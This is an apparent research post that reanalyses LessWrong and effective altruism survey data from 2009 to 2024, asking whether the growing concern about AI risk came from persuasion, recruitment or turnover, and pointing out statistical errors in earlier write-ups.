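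One reader called the stability the most significant finding in the survey. Another replied that if the readership had grown as fast as the sample, an improvement in people's thinking might not show up in the averages. The arithmetic supports this reply. Even if all 166 people from 2009 had returned and raised their answers to a question by 20 points, while everyone else answered as people had in 2009, the average would have risen by only three points. The 2011 results are therefore compatible with large changes of mind among the forum's first members.

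### Unfriendly AI from 2011 to 2016

AI's share of all respondents fell from 16.5% in 2011 to 13.5% in 2012, then rose to 14.2% in 2013 and 16.2% in 2014. The fall is about two standard errors and, taken alone, has a p-value of about 0.04. But nobody had predicted a fall between those two years in particular, and four surveys offer six pairs of years to compare. A single chi-square test of all four surveys gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the series is compatible with no change.

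Even if the fall was real, it could have come from a change in who took the survey rather than from anyone becoming less worried. About 500 people took both the 2011 and 2012 surveys, so more than half of each sample took only one of them. If the share choosing AI was five or six points lower among people who took only the 2012 survey than among those who took only the 2011 survey, that would account for the whole fall.

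The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports that the share of people choosing AI rose by one percentage point from 2014 to 2016. But it compares a share of those who answered the question in 2016 with a share of all respondents in 2014, the same mistake that exaggerated the growth of effective altruism on LessWrong. Among people who chose one of the eight listed disasters, 244 of 1,386 picked AI in 2014 and 271 of 1,542 did in 2016, both 17.6%.

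The correction reduces the reported rise for nuclear war from 4.8 points to 3.9, but a rise that large is still unlikely to occur by chance (p < 0.01). Namespace wondered whether new respondents or the state of the world caused the rise and concluded, "Who knows," and the totals can't show which it was.

### Turnover and the move away from LessWrong

In 2013, 638 respondents said they had taken an earlier LessWrong survey, which was 39% of all respondents and 45% of those who answered the question. Even if all 638 had taken the 2012 survey, 557 of its 1,195 respondents did not return, unless some of them were among the 215 people who left the question blank. In 2014, 757 respondents said they had taken an earlier survey and 598 said they had not.

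Respondents' ages also suggest steady replacement. The mean age rose only half a year in three years, from 27.2 in 2011 to 27.7 in 2014. Screwtape's *2022 Survey Results* (2023) compares this to a college campus, where the average age stays the same because new students keep arriving. If two fifths of the respondents changed each year, the newcomers would have had to be about two years younger, on average, than the people they replaced.

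The write-up of the 2013 survey reported that time in the community was not correlated with anything particularly interesting, and took this as a sign that the community failed to change people's views. That conclusion doesn't follow from a single year's data, because newcomers may have already agreed with veterans when they joined, and veterans who changed their minds may have left. The correlations also covered only numerical answers, so they did not include the vote on catastrophes.

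By 2016 the survey was reaching a different population. Of the 1,950 people who answered a question about which communities they were active in, only about 350 (18%) named LessWrong, while about 830 (43%) named Slate Star Codex. Of those who described their use of LessWrong, 54% read it without an account, up from 36% in 2014. Nearly 85% of respondents had not commented on the site in the past year. Namespace took the doubled turnout to mean that the community was alive but had moved elsewhere. The community had dispersed, but the organisers had also looked for respondents in more places, so the turnout is poor evidence of the community's health.

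The new respondents could explain other changes. The average estimate of the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rose from 72.1% in 2014 to 76.3% in 2016, far more than random variation would produce. In 2011, people with weaker ties to LessWrong had been more optimistic on this question, and the 2016 sample had more of them.

Of the 354 people who still counted themselves active on LessWrong, 38.4% identified as effective altruists, compared with 35.8% of those who answered in 2014. With so few people, the margin of error is about five points either way, so there is no good evidence that effective altruism became more common among the forum's users.

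The organisers also asked what people wanted from a successor to LessWrong. Of 1,459 respondents, 454 (31%) wanted it to focus less on AI and 184 (13%) wanted it to focus more. A similar question in 2011 might have shown whether the wish for less focus on AI was new.

### Three accounts of the rise of AI risk

Concern about AI risk became more common among effective altruists after 2015. Three possible explanations lead to different predictions: rationalists may have joined the movement and brought their concern with them, existing effective altruists may have been persuaded, or people with other priorities may have left or stopped answering surveys.

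| | Same people asked twice | Comparison by year of joining | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalists joined | Little change | Groups with many LessWrong recruits favour AI from the start | More AI supporters, no fewer supporters of other causes |
| Members were persuaded | They move towards AI | Each year's recruits become keener on AI over time | More AI supporters, fewer people who put other causes first |
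| Others left | Little change among those who stay | Each year's recruits shrink in number, and those left are keener on AI | No more AI supporters, fewer supporters of other causes |

All three could have happened together, so the useful question is how much each contributed.

An influx from LessWrong is a poor explanation for the rise after 2015, because LessWrong was becoming a less important source of recruits while AI's popularity was rising. LessWrong was the first contact for 31% of effective altruists in the 2014 survey and 20% in the 2015 survey, a fall only partly due to more people skipping the question. In the 2017 survey, it was no longer among the top five sources for people who had joined in 2016. The influx may still explain why AI had 332 supporters in 2014, when the movement was small and LessWrong was its largest source of recruits. Some later recruits may also have come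 from Slate Star Codex and other places where rationalists had gone.

Comparing the 2014 and 2015 totals cannot test the accounts, because the question about causes changed. *The 2017 Effective Altruism Survey* (2017) reports that there was no survey in 2016. The 2017 survey was therefore the first that could follow people's ratings over time.

### The same people asked twice

Hurford and Barnett used a scrambled form of respondents' email addresses to match 184 people who took both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. For each cause, they counted the people who raised it to a high priority and subtracted those who lowered it. The result was a net gain of 29 people for AI and 14 for other far-future causes, and a net loss of 8 for poverty and 13 for politics.

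They gave no significance tests for these shifts, but their percentages are enough to calculate some. Each test uses only the people who changed their answer, because those who gave the same answer twice don't show which way opinion was moving. If a cause was neither gaining nor losing support, the people who changed should be as likely to have moved toward it as away from it.

| Rating | Moved up to it | Moved down from it | p-value |
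|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a top or near-top priority | 36 | 7 | < 0.001 |
| AI as the top priority | 24 | 13 | 0.10 |
| Poverty as a top or near-top priority | 9 | 17 | 0.17 |
| Poverty as the top priority | 11 | 35 | < 0.001 |

A split as uneven as 36 to 7 would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. The share of these people who gave AI a high priority rose by about 16 percentage points in two years. Because they were the same people, the rise can't be explained by others joining or leaving, so at least some effective altruists had changed their minds.

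The 184 were only 8% of the effective altruists in the 2015 survey, and they had all stayed interested for two years and given the same email address twice. Those who had left effective altruism may have become less interested in AI, or may never have been interested. The third account predicts that people who put poverty first in 2015 were less likely to reappear in 2017. Hurford and Barnett could have checked this, but they did not report such a comparison.

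They also compared people who learned about effective altruism by 2013 with those who learned about it later. About half of the earlier group gave AI a high priority, and fewer of the later group did. From this and the matched answers, they suggested that more exposure to effective altruism makes people more inclined to support AI safety.

The comparison by year of joining is weaker evidence for this than it looks. LessWrong supplied a much larger share of the early recruits than of the later ones, so the early group may have favoured AI from the beginning. In a single survey, everyone who joined in 2012 has also been a member for the same length of time, so we cannot separate the effect of joining in a particular year from the effect of time spent as a member. Repeated surveys can help by showing whether the 2012 recruits gave different answers in 2015 and 2017.

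Hurford and Barnett found reason for this kind of caution in their own results on poverty. In 2017 newcomers were keener than veterans on poverty as a cause, which would fit people arriving with that concern and later moving on to others. But in 2015 newcomers had been less keen than veterans. If time in the movement were all that mattered, the difference should have gone the same way in both years.

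### Asking people whether they had changed

Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization* reports that 42% of effective altruists in the 2019 survey said they had changed their main cause since joining. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and existential risks, a group of causes that includes AI. About 23% of all respondents had therefore moved towards that group.

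This is good evidence for persuasion, from a much larger sample than Hurford and Barnett's 184. But it depends on people remembering their earlier views, and it excludes anyone who had left. The 54% also includes people who moved towards work on pandemics or nuclear war.

Recruitment probably also mattered. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, which covers the 2022 survey and a later supplement, asked people whether they would still have got involved if the community had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time. A majority (57%) thought it at least probable that they would have, but 31.5% thought it more likely that they would not have. If the latter group were right, a movement known for AI work would attract more people who already cared about AI, with or without LessWrong.

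Open Phil, a large funder of longtermist priority work (work aimed at the long-term future), asked people in 2020 what had been important in leading them to it. Their answers could help separate persuasion from recruitment. But Open Phil surveyed people who were doing this work or interested in it, so the answers can't show how many others heard the same arguments and were not convinced.

### Effective altruists in 2024

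*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports that AI's average rating has risen steadily since 2015 and was tied for first place with global health and poverty in 2024. Part of the early rise reflects a general increase, since respondents rated most causes higher in each survey between 2015 and 2020. They could do this because rating one cause higher did not require rating another lower. Since 2022, only the average ratings of AI and animal welfare have gone up.

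When Pedersen and Moss asked people to divide the movement's resources among causes, the split was more even. On average, respondents gave about 37% to near-term causes that help people, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to near-term causes that help animals. People who called themselves highly engaged gave 38.9% to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% for everyone else. Engagement was the strongest predictor of people's priorities in an analysis that also included the year they got involved.

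All three accounts can explain this. Involvement may persuade people that AI matters, people who don't think so may lose interest, and those who arrive already worried about AI may find more to do. A reader pointed out that the 2024 survey seemed to have about 40% fewer respondents than the 2022 survey, and that a group's share could rise while its numbers fell. For example, if the number of respondents fell from 3,000 to 1,800, and the number who put AI first fell from 900 to 630, AI's share would rise from 30% to 35% even though 270 fewer people chose it.

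The meaning of the question may also have changed. Hurford and colleagues counted AI as a far-future cause in 2014. A reader of the 2024 results asked why anyone would call AI longtermist, since many effective altruists now expected it to be dangerous within ten years. Moss replied that people who rated AI highly still gave much more to longtermist causes, so most of them still seem to link AI with longtermism.

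### LessWrong readers in 2022 and 2024

Screwtape's 2022 results include no vote on which catastrophe is most likely, so they cannot extend the series on unfriendly AI, although two related questions continued.

| LessWrong survey | Average chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe | Median | Median year of the Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 73.1% | 80% | 2067 |
| 2011 | 67.6% | 80% | 2080 |
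| 2014 | 72.1% | 80% | 2090 |
| 2016 | 76.3% | 80% | 2080 |
| 2022 | 59.2% | 70% | 2043 |
| 2024 | 61.3% | 70% | 2040 |

The 2024 survey asked for the chance of a catastrophe instead of the chance of avoiding one, so the question now matched its title. The average answer was 38.7%, which the table subtracts from 100% to get 61.3%. That is close to the 59.2% from 2022, so readers' fears had hardly changed. Comparing 38.7% directly with 59.2% would wrongly suggest a dramatic change.

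Respondents expected the Singularity much earlier in 2022 than in 2014, and this shift is much larger than any in the surveys up to 2016. About a quarter of answers were 2060 or earlier in 2014, and about three quarters were in 2022. It is more likely that both old and new readers changed their views than that new members account for the whole shift, since it would be strange for so many newcomers to agree on early dates while longtime readers held to late ones. New members could in principle account for it, though. If nobody had changed their mind, two thirds of the 2022 respondents would have had to be newcomers who all expected the Singularity by 2060, and 72% said they had never taken a LessWrong survey before.

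The membership had certainly changed. The share of respondents who worked in or studied AI was 2.8% in 2014, 18% in 2022 and 15% in 2024, though the 2022 and 2024 surveys were small, with 186 and 279 respondents. Just over half of the 2024 respondents had taken an earlier survey, up from a quarter in 2022. The mean age rose from 30.1 to 32 in the 22 months between those two surveys, about as much as if the same people had grown older. Recent surveys include an ID key that sometimes lets the organiser compare one person's answers across years. LessWrong's index shows that Screwtape opened another survey in December 2025.

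Dual identification is even harder to follow. In 2022, 74 people, or 40% of all respondents, named effective altruism as a community they belonged to. The published figure of 71.2% is a share of the 104 people who seem to have named any neighbouring community. In 2024 the form offered "yes", "sorta" and "no", and the answers were 26%, 31% and 43%. The 26% is lower than the 39% who identified as effective altruists in 2016, but higher than the 18% who took part in the community that year. Adding "sorta" brings it to 57%. None of these comparisons is reliable, because a person who would have answered "yes" to a two-choice question might well choose "sorta" when it is offered.

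### How later writers use the old figures

Later accounts sometimes repeat the numbers correctly but use them to support claims about something else. Longterm Wiki's *LessWrong* rates the forum's influence on AI safety as high, and part of its evidence is that 31% of respondents to the 2014 effective altruism survey first heard of the movement there. The percentage is right if "respondents" means the 813 self-described effective altruists. But it measures how people found effective altruism, and someone who found it on LessWrong might have supported only malaria charities. It is also the highest available estimate. Other samples put LessWrong's share between about 10% and 21%.

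The same table illustrates the size of the LessWrong community with survey totals of about 3,000 respondents in 2016 and 558 in 2023. These totals are not comparable, because the 2016 organisers had set out to find people who had left the forum. Only about 350 of the 2016 respondents said they were still active on it, which is fewer than the 2023 total. Turnout also depends on publicity, as Screwtape acknowledged when the total fell to 279 in 2024, a year in which Screwtape had put less effort into publicising the survey.

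Histories of effective altruists' priorities tend to leave out the 2014 survey. Pedersen and Moss call the 2015 survey the first, and Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) also begins its trends in 2015, describing global health and poverty as dominant in the early surveys. Starting in 2015 is sensible for a chart of ratings, because respondents gave none in 2014, but it makes support for work on AI risk look more recent than it was. Two fifths of the effective altruists in the 2014 survey already supported such work, and poverty's lead that year depends on how one groups the other causes.
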